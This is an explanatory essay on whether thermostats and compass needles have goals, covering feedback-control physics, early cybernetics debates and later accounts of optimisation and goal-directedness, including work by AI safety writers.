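# Do thermostats and compasses have goals, and what do they lack when they break?

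## How do a thermostat and a compass work, and what is the question about them?

A thermostat is a switch that turns a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A magnetic compass is a magnetised needle that turns on a pivot until it lines up with the Earth's magnetic field. Both devices restore a particular state after a disturbance. If someone opens a window in January, the heated room cools, then warms up again once they shut it. If someone flicks the needle, it swings back to north. Because of this behaviour, engineers and philosophers have long used the two devices as test cases for what it means to have a goal.

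In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau starts with two cases he considers easy. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is a goal-directed system, and a pendulum returning to rest is not. The thermostat and the compass are harder to classify. Their steady return to one state looks like the pursuit of something, but the resemblance weakens when they fail. A thermostat wired to a dead heater keeps closing its switch, and a compass needle next to a loudspeaker magnet settles on the wrong direction as firmly as it would on north. Neither device contains anything that registers the failure, whereas a woodpecker that found no grubs would presumably try another tree.

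### The thermostat

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with the example of a household furnace and gives the parts their standard names. A sensor measures the air temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the set point, the target temperature someone has chosen on the dial. If the room is too cold, the controller switches on the furnace (the actuator), which heats the house (the process). The warmer air reaches the sensor, and the cycle starts again.

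InspectAPedia's *Thermostat Temperature Response* describes the traditional round Honeywell wall thermostat, in which a coil made of two bonded metals winds and unwinds with the temperature because the metals expand at different rates. As the coil moves, it tips a small glass bulb containing mercury. When the room cools far enough, the mercury runs across two contacts and closes the heater's circuit. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the bulb tips, so the set point is just a mechanical adjustment. Because the circuit is only ever open or closed, turning the dial from 65 °F to 95 °F does not warm a cold room any faster.

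A thermostat with a single threshold would repeatedly switch the heater on and off whenever the temperature hovered there. Thermostats avoid this with two thresholds, one slightly below the set point and one slightly above. The tutorial *Relay Control* gives the typical gap between them in home heating as 0.5 to 1 degree Fahrenheit. Between the thresholds, the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room temperature crossed last, so the thermostat needs one bit of memory.

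Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback, meaning that the measured gap between the current state and a target drives action that reduces the gap. "Negative" means only that the action opposes the gap. A thermostat turns the heat on when the room is below the set point and off when it is above.

Suppose the set point is 20 °C, the switch turns the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, and the air outside is at 5 °C. If the heater ran continuously, it could hold the room at 35 °C, 30 degrees above the outside air. The room has a time constant of 5 hours, which means that every 5 hours the gap between its temperature and the temperature it is drifting towards shrinks to about 37 per cent of what it was.

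With the heater off, the room drifts towards 5 °C. It begins at 20.5 °C, which is 15.5 degrees above the outside air, and the switch closes when that difference has fallen to 14.5 degrees. The cooling phase therefore lasts

5 hours × ln(15.5 / 14.5) ≈ 0.33 hours, or about 20 minutes.

With the heater on, the room drifts towards 35 °C. It now starts 15.5 degrees below that value, and the switch opens when 14.5 degrees remain, so the heating phase also lasts about 20 minutes. The two phases match only because 20 °C happens to lie halfway between 5 °C and 35 °C. In colder weather the same rule yields a different rhythm:

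| Air outside | Heater on for | Heater off for | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| 0 °C | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| −5 °C | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| −15 °C | without a break | never | settles at 15 °C |

The thermostat has no outdoor sensor and does not need one, because cold weather makes the temperature of the room fall faster. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, makes the same point with a car's cruise control, which holds its speed on a hill without any means of detecting the hill. A timer, by contrast, has no feedback. If it ran the heater for 20 minutes in every 40, it would keep this room near 20 °C as long as the air outside stayed at 5 °C. On a day at 0 °C, it would keep the same schedule and the room would cool to about 15 °C.

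In the last row of the table, it is −15 °C outside and even continuous heating lifts the room only to 15 °C, so the temperature never reaches 20.5 °C and the switch never opens. The textbook's rule for the designer is that the furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. Regulation also has a limit at the warm end because a heater can add heat but cannot remove it, as the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* notes. On a hot afternoon, the room warms up with the heater off. This system holds the room near 20 °C only when the outside air is between roughly −10 °C and 20 °C.

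In a real room, the temperature can also overshoot the thresholds. Exeter's graphs for a small domestic cooker show temperature swings clearly wider than the gap between the thresholds, because the heating element stores heat and keeps releasing it after the switch opens. NetLogo's *Thermostat*, a simulation for students, highlights another cause of overshoot, the delay before heat from the heater reaches the thermometer.

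A thermostat regulates the temperature at its sensor, which may not be the temperature people care about. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from his thermostat. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, he gets cold in his study unless he resets the dial, even though every part of the heating system is doing what it always does.

### The compass

The compass needle is a small bar magnet, and the Earth's field turns it towards north. The turning force, or torque, has the size

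torque = mB sin θ,

where m is the strength of the needle's magnetism (its magnetic moment), B is the strength of the field and θ is the needle's angle from north. Only the horizontal part of the Earth's field counts here, as the University of Alabama's *Interaction of a Magnetic Moment with a Magnetic Field* points out, because an ordinary compass needle can turn only in the horizontal plane. The torque is zero when the needle points north, half its maximum at 30 degrees and greatest at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees it is zero again, so that a needle pointing exactly south would in principle stay there, but the slightest nudge would send it round.

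The same facts look different in terms of energy. The needle's magnetic energy is

U = −mB cos θ,

a formula that the University of Rhode Island's *Magnetic Dipole in Uniform Magnetic Field* derives by adding up the torque over the angle. The energy is lowest, at −mB, when the needle points north and highest, at +mB, when it points south. Pushing the needle from north to east takes an amount of work equal to mB, and the needle gives that energy back as motion when the hand lets go.

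The field alone does not bring the needle to rest. It accelerates the needle all the way to north, so the needle overshoots, and the field then slows it and pulls it back. MIT's animation *The Earth and a Giant Dip Needle (Far)* shows an enormous needle oscillating in the Earth's field without damping; it would line up with the field only if something damped the motion. In a real compass, friction turns a little of the needle's energy of motion into heat with every swing, until the needle comes to rest in the direction set by the field.

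Unlike the compass, the thermostat has a stored target and a part that responds to the difference between target and measurement. The angle θ appears in the equation, but no component of the compass measures it, and nothing in the needle represents north. According to the essay *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the external field fixes the needle's resting position as completely as the wind fixes the direction of a vane. A laboratory exercise from the University of Alabama illustrates this. Students set a coil at right angles to the Earth's field and raise the current until the needle rests at 45 degrees, halfway between the two fields. The needle has not been thwarted, because it still lies along the combined field, as it always does.

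The torque on a compass needle at a given angle has the same mathematical form as gravity's torque on a pendulum, and Bedau's pendulum was meant to be the easy example of a system without a goal. Anyone who grants a goal to the compass must either grant one to the pendulum or find a relevant difference between them.

### Where the device ends

So far "the thermostat" has been a loose term. The textbook places the sensor and the controller in the unit on the wall, and treats the furnace and the house as separate parts of the system. The wall unit alone opens and closes a circuit as the air around it cools and warms, but it does not bring anything back to 20 °C. If someone carried it into the garage, with its wires still connected to the furnace, it would go on switching by the same rule while the living room became far too hot or too cold. The wall unit and the furnace together make a device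 that produces heat on cold days. The system returns to a set temperature only when it includes the room, because the feedback passes through the room's air.

The compass raises the same difficulty. A needle has no preferred direction without a magnetic field, so the thing that returns to north is a needle in a field. It is fair to reply that no animal survives without surroundings either, and that nobody counts the forest as part of the woodpecker, but this doesn't settle what counts as part of a thermostat.

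Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use the thermostat to illustrate that an observer can draw such a boundary in several plausible ways. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, went further and argued that the same physical system may or may not show goal-directed behaviour, depending on what one defines as the agent. The boundary can even include people. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat fails that test because it would keep its old rule if the heater changed. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat.

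The choice also affects what counts as failure. In the house with the new ovens, the wall unit works perfectly, but the study is cold. Whether "the thermostat" has failed depends on whether the term refers to the wall unit or to the house's heating.

### Whose goal is it?

People make thermostats to keep rooms comfortable and compasses to show where north is. A device's design purpose is what it was made or is used for, as its maker or user sees it. This can differ from any goal the device itself has. The laboratory guide *The Magnetic Field*, from Bowling Green State University, describes using a compass needle to trace the field lines around a magnet. Someone doing this has no interest in north, and the Earth's field may interfere. The needle still obeys the same law as before, even though the user's purpose has changed.

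The distinction is harder to see in a thermostat because the target is physically inside the device, but a person put it there. *The Things We Do* contrasts this with a human driver, whose desired speed other people cannot set directly. If a passenger asks him to slow down, he may speed up to annoy her. Several writers conclude that the thermostat's target is not its own. In *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopaedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call the thermostat the classic simple example of a goal-directed system, but one whose designers built in its primary goals. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) rejects the idea that a thermostat controls anything by purely mechanical means, because humans built it to act as it does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies the thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than an agent,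 since it keeps its set point but uses it only to compare temperatures. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties goal-directedness to the way a living thing maintains the conditions of its own existence, and warns against reducing it to a target that a designer has imposed.

But a target's origin alone cannot settle whether the goal is the system's own. Heylighen and Joslyn also hold that natural selection built the goal of survival into every organism. If a goal that came from outside could never be a system's own, survival would not be an organism's own goal either. A defender of the distinction has to say what else the woodpecker has. Obvious candidates are the ability to change its targets and a stake in reaching them. For now, it is enough to treat whether a device has a goal of its own as a separate question from what people want from it.

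### The maximisation criterion

One answer looks only at what a system does and ignores its designers and inner parts. Physicists often talk this way without meaning much by it. The lecture notes *Magnets*, for example, explain the needle's motion by saying that "the system seeks minimum energy". That energy is −mB cos θ, so one can also describe the compass as maximising mB cos θ. For the heating system, a natural quantity to maximise would be the negative of the gap between room temperature and set point, which is greatest when the gap is zero. Heylighen and Joslyn allow for something close to this when they write that, in the most general case, a goal can be a function that ranks a system's states by value, with control as the continuing effort to maximise it.

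According to the maximisation criterion, a system has a goal if it systematically maximises some function, called its maximand. On this criterion, the thermostat and the compass both have goals, even though only the thermostat stores a target.

The first question is whether systematic maximisation is sufficient for having a goal, given how many things in nature settle into a state of lowest energy. The second is what is missing when such a device fails. On the night at −15 °C, when the heater runs continuously and the room stays at 15 °C, the wall unit's switch is closed, as it would be if the heater had died.

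## Why did the first cyberneticists call such machines purposeful?

The thermostat was a philosophical example a generation before cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued that purpose must be more than a tendency towards an end state. Cooling water tends to become ice and a rolling body tends to come to rest, but nothing in either process happens for the sake of its last stage. People single out the freezing point because the change there is striking, but it has no more influence over the cooling than any temperature above it.

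Perry then looked at a stronger pattern, which he called complementary adjustment, in which a system uses its own reserve of energy to cancel an outside disturbance. A candle flame does not qualify, because it does nothing to oppose a gust of wind and regains its shape only because the gust has stopped. The governor of a steam engine is an example of the pattern. *The Engineering of Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains that James Watt's governor of 1788 has two metal balls that spin around a shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls fly outwards and reduce the flow of steam; when it slows down, they drop and let in more. Perry put a house with a furnace and a thermostat in the same class. He considered it irrelevant that people design such mechanisms, since the same mechanisms might have arisen in nature.

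Perry still preferred not to call the thermostat purposive. He wrote that it would not be nonsense to call the chosen temperature good for the house and an open window bad, but he wanted to keep those words for adjustment that is modifiable. A thermostat responds to cold by a fixed rule, and a steady temperature is the result. The response would happen because of that result only if it stopped occurring when it no longer kept the temperature steady. A thermostat wired to a dead heater fails this test, because its switch goes on closing. Perry judged animal instincts, such as the autumn migration of birds, by the same standard and counted them as automatic too.

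### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow argued that some machines are purposeful in their own right. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between an actual and an intended state.

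The three men proposed to study any object by its inputs and outputs alone, leaving its inner structure aside. They called this the behavioristic method, and they sorted behaviour by a series of divisions:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output. It is passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
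- Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog has none, because the strike is over before any nerve impulse could alter it.
- Behaviour with feedback may also be predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

The first cyberneticists called purposeful behaviour with negative feedback "teleological". The word traditionally suggested that a future event could cause a present one. They dropped that suggestion, since a machine that steers by its present error needs no future cause.

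Only some machines count as purposeful in this scheme. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any particular final condition. Designers make a roulette wheel to favour no outcome. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is no part of how the gun works. Rosenblueth and colleagues regarded a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as intrinsically purposeful, because it corrects its own course towards a ship.

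"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) mentions neither the thermostat nor the compass, but a heating system fits easily into its classification. The system burns fuel, so its behaviour is active. It is purposeful because it works towards a final condition, in which the room's temperature matches the set point. It uses feedback because the measured gap between the two temperatures controls the furnace, but it doesn't use prediction, since it doesn't forecast the weather. The thermostat on the wall, taken alone, is classified differently. It controls energy that stays outside it, in the furnace, and the paper counts this as passive behaviour, with the soaring flight of a bird as an example. Only active behaviour could be purposeful under this scheme, so the thermostat has a purpose only if the furnace is counted as part of the device.

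The first cyberneticists began their account of purpose with voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses to bring the glass to his mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. An experimenter can produce a movement by stimulating the motor regions of the brain, but the cyberneticists thought that this bypasses the purpose that would normally set it off. They inferred that a science of behaviour needs the concept of purpose, even if its definition is vague.

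The cyberneticists' most striking evidence was that machines and people can fail in similar ways. If a machine steering towards a moving light overshoots, the error turns it back the other way. If it then overshoots by more each time, its swings grow until it misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, have a similar difficulty when they lift a glass of water to drink. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that the cerebellum's main task is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The similarity is a good reason to think that the patient's arm and the machine share a kind of mechanism, but a weaker reason to think that they share purposes, since the patient wants a drink whether or not his hand shakes.

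### Taylor's compass

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost every step of the 1943 paper's argument. He noted that its definition of behaviour was so broad that a perfectly still object "behaves" if other objects move around it. Its definition of a goal relied on the word "correlation", which the paper used once and never explained. In the ordinary sense of the word, two things are correlated if they are related to each other in some way, and any object that comes to rest is related in some way to something. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

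One of Taylor's examples was the compass needle. If someone pushes it aside, it returns to a definite spatial relation with the Earth's magnetic field, which looks like a goal as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had defined one. The needle even seems to have negative feedback, which Taylor explained as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object and opposing what it is doing. Each time the needle swings past north, the field reverses the swing.

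Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. Ernst von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), records that they classified the compass needle's behaviour as passive. But they conceded that it seemed desirable to regard its return as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. They made a similar concession for a weighted roulette wheel.

The 1943 scheme had made purposeful behaviour a subdivision of active behaviour, but this concession made some passive behaviour purposeful too. It is also hard to call the compass purposeful without saying the same of a pendulum returning to rest, which follows the same form of equation, or a marble settling in a bowl, an example the philosopher Ernest Nagel later made familiar. The thermostat would still count as purposeful, but so would nearly everything that settles down.

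Rosenblueth and Wiener could not easily have refused to call a compass needle purposeful. In 1943 they had defined negative feedback as control by the margin of error between an object's state and its goal. The torque on a needle depends on its angle from north, so the error appears to control the needle, at least to an observer who looks only at inputs and outputs. The needle has no part that measures the angle, but that is a fact about its inner structure, which their method excluded.

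The thermostat's heating system is active and the compass is not, and the first cyberneticists could still insist on this difference. But it does little to explain purpose, because a clockwork toy that runs blindly into walls also supplies its own energy.

### Purpose as desire and belief

*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a question that Rosenblueth and Wiener put to their critic in the same reply. If a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down, what important difference does it make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being is driving or mechanical sense organs and controls are guiding it? An observer on the pavement who sees the car turn whenever the man turns has the same evidence in both cases.

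Taylor first gave his own account of purpose in a rejoinder. He argued that an agent acts purposefully if it desires some outcome and believes that its behaviour will help bring it about. He added that an agent does not need to watch its own behaviour to learn its purpose, even if everybody else does. On this view, the two cars differ because the human driver wants to hit the man, while the automatic car has no desires, though whoever built it may have wanted the man dead. Taylor also pointed out that Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis more than thirty years earlier, with some of the same examples.

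Taylor's account works well for actions that have no chance of success. A woodpecker may drill into a tree that contains no grubs. It is plainly hunting, yet there is no grub for it to reach a "definite correlation" with, or to give off a signal that guides it. Taylor can say that the bird wants grubs and thinks the tree contains some. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have to find the goal in something other than the object the bird is trying to reach.

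Taylor used "belief" so broadly that it is hard to say why a thermostat has none. He wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair, and he used "desire" just as broadly. A defender of the thermostat may then ask why it does not believe that closing its switch will warm the room. A natural answer is that the man's belief affects other things he does. He is startled when he hits the floor, and he looks at the legs of the next chair before he sits down. A thermostat whose heater has died does nothing similar. Whether or not belief also requires an internal model, the thermostat fails this test. The amoeba, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had counted as purposeful, may fail it too.

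### A reference inside the device

Other writers tried to save the feedback account without appealing to beliefs. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, thought psychologists had misread the engineering. Wiener's 1948 diagram of a control system has an arrow marked "input" leading into the part that makes the comparison. This arrow represents the reference signal, the value with which the system compares what it senses. In a thermostat, this is the set point. Psychologists mistook the reference signal for a stimulus from the environment.

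Powers's central claim is that control systems control what they sense. He described this with two equations. The first gives the system's output as a function of its input, and the second gives the input as the combined effect of that output and outside disturbances. Both hold at the same time, so an analyst has to solve them together.

A simple case shows what follows. Suppose a heater adjusts its power smoothly instead of switching on and off, and raises the room above the outside temperature by 99 degrees for every degree of error, up to the limit of its power. If T is the room temperature and the set point is 20 °C, then

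heating = 99 × (20 − T)

T = outside temperature + heating.

Solving the pair of equations gives T = (outside temperature + 99 × 20) / 100. The room settles at 19.85 °C when it is 5 °C outside, and at 19.75 °C when it is −5 °C outside. The 10-degree drop outside cools the room by only a tenth of a degree because the heating now warms it by 24.75 degrees instead of 14.85. The room follows changes in the reference temperature much more closely. If someone turns the dial to 22 °C while it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at 21.83 °C.

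A compass needle, by contrast, lines up with whatever magnetic field surrounds it, as it did next to the students' coil. Nothing in the needle compares a measured direction with a stored one. If someone magnetised it at an angle, its painted tip could come to rest east of north, which looks a little like changing a set point, but its magnetic axis would still lie along the field.

Taylor described a feedback mechanism as one whose effects become causes of its own later behaviour. Von Glasersfeld objected that the same effect does not always lead to the same behaviour, because the response also depends on the reference value. At 18 °C, a thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heater on, while one set to 16 °C leaves it off. The compass is therefore a misleading example, because the external field alone determines where its needle comes to rest.

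This answer is better than the concession of 1950, but von Glasersfeld gave the 1943 essay too much credit for it. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote of signals that come from the goal, and the goal of their light-seeking machine is the light. They did not say that the machine must hold a reference of its own. Adding that requirement separates the thermostat from the compass, but it also gives up the purely behavioristic method, because it concerns what is inside the machine.

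The reference is also not always easy to find. A household thermostat has a dial, but Watt's governor need not have a separate part that stores the desired speed. The weight of the balls and the shape of the linkage determine that speed. An engineer can work out the speed at which the governor holds the engine and call it the reference. A critic could ask why the place where a compass needle comes to rest, which can also be worked out, isn't a reference too. The best reply is that the governor acts on a steam supply to offset changes in load, much as Perry said, whereas the needle has nothing comparable to act on. That reply relies on how the governor opposes disturbances rather than on a stored value.

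Powers reserved the word "purpose" for reference signals that living things generate themselves, because in an artificial device a user sets the reference from outside. In his example experiment, a person has to keep a moving marker next to a fixed line, but could just as well keep it a constant distance away. The experimenter cannot reset the person's target directly, and can only stop and persuade the person to adopt a different one. A helmsman who remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north can likewise choose to hold the compass reading several degrees east of his intended course.

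Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician whose distinction von Glasersfeld adopts, used prepositions to sort out the remaining ambiguity. When someone tired of buying matches designs a cigarette lighter, lighting cigarettes is the purpose *for* it. Archaeologists who dig up an unknown object and discover that it makes a flame may call making a flame the purpose *of* it. Pask added that any system with a purpose for it also has a purpose *in* it. By this rule, indicating north is a purpose in the compass because people made it to do that, however the needle works.

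Pask's "in" is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the compass, the thermostat and the roulette wheel alike. Von Glasersfeld complained that the 1943 paper had called the wheel purposeless, even though a wheel that failed to produce random numbers would be a costly failure. His complaint could be answered from the paper's own discussion of the clock, which says that a device can have a design purpose without behaving purposefully. Pask's vocabulary separates the design purpose from the question of how a device works, but von Glasersfeld still needed the internal reference to answer that question.

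The feedback account still has defenders. The neuroscientist Henry Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, thinks the early cyberneticists misunderstood how control systems work, but he still calls the thermostat "a teleological machine". Like Powers, he thinks organisms differ from existing artefacts chiefly in who sets the reference. He also argues that the usual search for a function linking input to output must fail for such a machine, and illustrates this with invented data in which the room temperature barely changes while the heating bill goes up and down.

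Yin overstates this last point. In the example above, the heating is exactly 99 times the gap between 20 °C and the room temperature, so it is a function of room temperature as long as nobody touches the dial. The function is hard to see in practice because a tenth of a degree at the thermometer corresponds to almost 10 degrees of heating. Yin is right about his more important claim, that one needs both the current temperature and the set point to predict what the thermostat will do. It does not follow that the set point is, as he puts it, "a representation of a future state". If the dial is at 25 °C and the heater is broken, there may be no such future state to represent.

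## Is it enough that a device systematically maximises some function?

Under the maximisation criterion, a system has a goal if it regularly achieves the highest value open to it of some function V. This function, called the maximand, assigns a number to each possible outcome. Unlike Powers's account, the criterion does not require a reference inside the device.

The compass systematically maximises V = mB cos θ, although not at every moment. V rises and falls as the needle swings back and forth past north, and stays at its maximum only once the needle has come to rest.

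For the heating system, a natural choice is V = −(T − 20)², where T is the room temperature. V is zero at 20 °C and negative at any other temperature. As the room drifts between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, V averages about −0.08. When it is 5 °C outside, a heater running steadily at half power would do slightly better than the thermostat, because it would hold the room at exactly 20 °C. With no heating, the room would be at 5 °C and V would be −225. The thermostat therefore maximises V only roughly, but most people would accept that as close enough.

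The system also passes on the night at −15 °C, when continuous heating leaves the room at 15 °C. V is then −25, but switching the heater off for even a minute would lower it further, so −25 is the highest value the system can reach. If the heater fails, the room cools to the outside temperature whether the switch is open or closed, so both positions give the same value. The broken system therefore still passes, which suggests that the criterion may not show what a device lacks when it breaks.

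### A proof that everything passes

The larger problem is the word "some". Since the criterion allows any function as a maximand, a short proof shows that every system meets it:

1. Take any system, and let b be everything it actually does from start to finish.
2. Let V assign 1 to b and 0 to every other possible course of behaviour.
3. Since 1 is greater than 0, no alternative has a higher value than b, so the system has maximised V.
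4. Nothing in these steps depends on what the system is, so every system maximises some function.

Requiring the system to maximise V every time does not help. Suppose a device's next step depends on what has happened to it so far. Let V give one point for the step the device would in fact take in each situation, and none for any other step. The device then scores a point every time. If the points add up, a thermostat that wears out its contacts after ten years might collect more by breaking its rule once and lasting longer. Defining V to give no points after the first departure from the rule prevents this.

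A rock therefore maximises staying where it is, and a screwdriver maximises passing on whatever twist a hand gives it. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

Fernandez was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had used the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Its motors might be wired to a random number generator. A robot trying to twitch as much as possible would have reason to protect its motors and power supply, but the random robot doesn't protect them. If its motors burn out on a Tuesday, the function constructed to match its behaviour assigns 1 to burning out on that Tuesday. A function can be constructed in the same way for a thermostat that keeps its switch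 closed all night on a dead heater.

Shah was criticising the use of coherence arguments to show that very capable agents would have goals. In one such argument, someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can take three pennies from this person and leave them with the fruit they started with. Such examples are a reason to expect a very capable agent to have consistent preferences, so that an observer could describe it as maximising the expected value of some function. A system with a goal can be described this way, but Shah objected that the description does not show that the agent has goals, because it fits the twitching robot equally well.

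In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace notes that others made Shah's observation before him, but argues that coherence arguments still push agents towards goals. She may be right about agents that already want things, but her version of the arguments begins with "whatever things you care about", and the dispute is over whether a thermostat cares about anything.

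### Choosing the maximand beforehand

Few people who use the maximisation criterion mean to include rocks. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, mentions the argument that whatever outcome a system produces is what it was "optimising" for. Dovetail does not consider this a serious challenge, but thinks a good definition should clear it up. The obvious thing to try is a stricter reading of "systematically", since the proof used the weakest one possible.

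One could require an observer to choose the function before seeing what happens. This would prevent the observer from fitting the function to the behaviour afterwards, like a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. But the rock would still qualify, since anyone can predict that it will stay where it is. The requirement would also allow a function that gives points for following the thermostat's switching rule, because an engineer with the circuit diagram can write that function down in advance.

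A stricter version would allow only functions of the state at a given moment, such as the angle of a needle or the temperature of a room, and would exclude functions that assign the same value to every state. The twitching robot then fails, because it leaves each position soon after reaching it. But the rock still passes, because it maximises a function that assigns 1 to its present position and 0 to all others. The stricter version also excludes some real goals, such as a night watchman's goal of visiting every room once an hour, because his position at any one moment doesn't show whether he has achieved it.

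In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests a better reason for choosing the function beforehand. A goal should help predict what a system will do in new circumstances. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, while the other looks up each position in a table of moves. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The program that calculates its moves still plays perfectly, but the one that uses the table loses to almost anyone.

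The thermostat gives a mixed result on this test. "It keeps the room near 20 °C" is a good prediction for a cold snap or an open window, even if the thermostat has never been exposed to either. But if someone replaced the furnace with a cooling unit on the same wires, a system that did whatever brought the room to 20 °C would reverse its switch. The thermostat would still close the switch when the room was cold, making the room colder. In this respect it is like the program with the table.

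Shah's test still needs a rule about which goals count. The goal "follow this particular policy" also perfectly predicts what the program with the table will do under the new rules. Shah wanted to count human well-being as a goal and to exclude "follow this policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A", but admitted he had no theoretical way to separate them.

### The bottle cap and the liver

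On another approach, a system maximises a function to the extent that the function's value is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. The heating system does very well by this measure, with an average V of −0.08 instead of −225. Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, argues that this kind of definition is too broad. A bottle cap meets it by keeping in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill sooner or later, but the cap is not optimising anything. Filan describes it as a rigid object designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in the bottle.

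Filan credits the example to Abram Demski but does not find it completely convincing, because the cap is arguably easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. He therefore adds a second example, his own liver, which is too complicated for that objection to apply. If his liver stopped working, he could not earn money, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would leave him with much more in the bank. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is maximising his bank balance. It breaks down waste products and makes proteins, which affects his income only indirectly.

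The comparison can also go wrong in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing the board game Go and trying hard to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is plainly not trying to lose. Similarly, suppose that a second, more precise thermostat takes over whenever someone removes the first. The room would stay closer to 20 °C without the first thermostat, even though that thermostat had been regulating the temperature.

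One could reply to Filan's example by pointing out that a player who only wanted his side to win would do best to let Shin play, so by carrying on he falls short of that goal. But this doesn't show that he lacks the goal.

Filan concludes that a definition of optimisation should refer to how a system works internally. One reader of his post suggested that an optimiser must sense some state of affairs, have at least two possible actions that affect that state, and link sensing to action in a way that tends to raise the value of some function. The bottle cap fails because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver responds to the blood but not to the bank account, so it does not count as optimising the account. A heating system meets all three requirements, whereas a compass needle seems to fail because it has no part that measures its angle. This is a sensible way to separate the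 two devices, but it means that maximising a function is not enough.

### Starting points and disturbances

A defender who wants to rely only on outward behaviour can require more of it. Perhaps a system must reach the same result from many starting points and recover if something knocks it off course. Alex Flint uses these two requirements to define an optimising system in *The ground of optimization*. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the target configuration set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

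His simplest physical example is a ball in a valley. The basin of attraction is everywhere in the valley the ball could be placed, and the target is the bottom. The ball still ends up there if someone pushes it as it rolls, so the ball and the valley together are an optimising system. The basin has limits, since a ball placed outside the valley will roll somewhere else, and a cube would not roll to the bottom.

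Flint's definition excludes most of the counterexamples to the maximisation criterion. A capped bottle of water has no target set smaller than its basin. The water stays where it was, and a molecule that gets outside does not tend to return. A rock on a beach likewise stays in one piece without evolving towards anything, and the twitching robot has no target either. Moving billiard balls eventually come to rest, but nudging one changes where they all stop. A satellite pushed out of its orbit settles into a different one.

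The compass and the heating system both qualify. The needle comes to rest pointing north from almost any starting angle. The heated room settles into its usual cycle from any starting temperature, as long as the heater can handle the weather. On the night at −15 °C, the system is outside its basin. Flint says that an optimising system in that position "dies", which seems a little strong, since the heating system will work again when the weather improves.

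For something as simple as a compass, Flint's two demands are equivalent. The needle's future depends only on its present angle and speed, so flicking it to 40 degrees has the same effect as starting it there. If it reaches north from every starting point, it will also recover from every flick. Ernest Nagel treated the two demands as separate conditions, and more complicated systems can meet one without the other. Flint also does not say how much smaller than the basin the target has to be. He does exclude the universe as a whole, or counts it as an extremely weak case, because although it tends towards disorder, almost all of its possible configurations are already disordered.

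Flint does not claim that everything that meets his definition has a goal. He counts a tree as an optimising system because it grows towards its full size even after someone cuts off a branch, but he does not count it as a goal-directed agent, because it has no central part that directs the growth. Someone who uses his definition to defend the maximisation criterion has to go further than Flint and accept that a ball rolling downhill has a goal.

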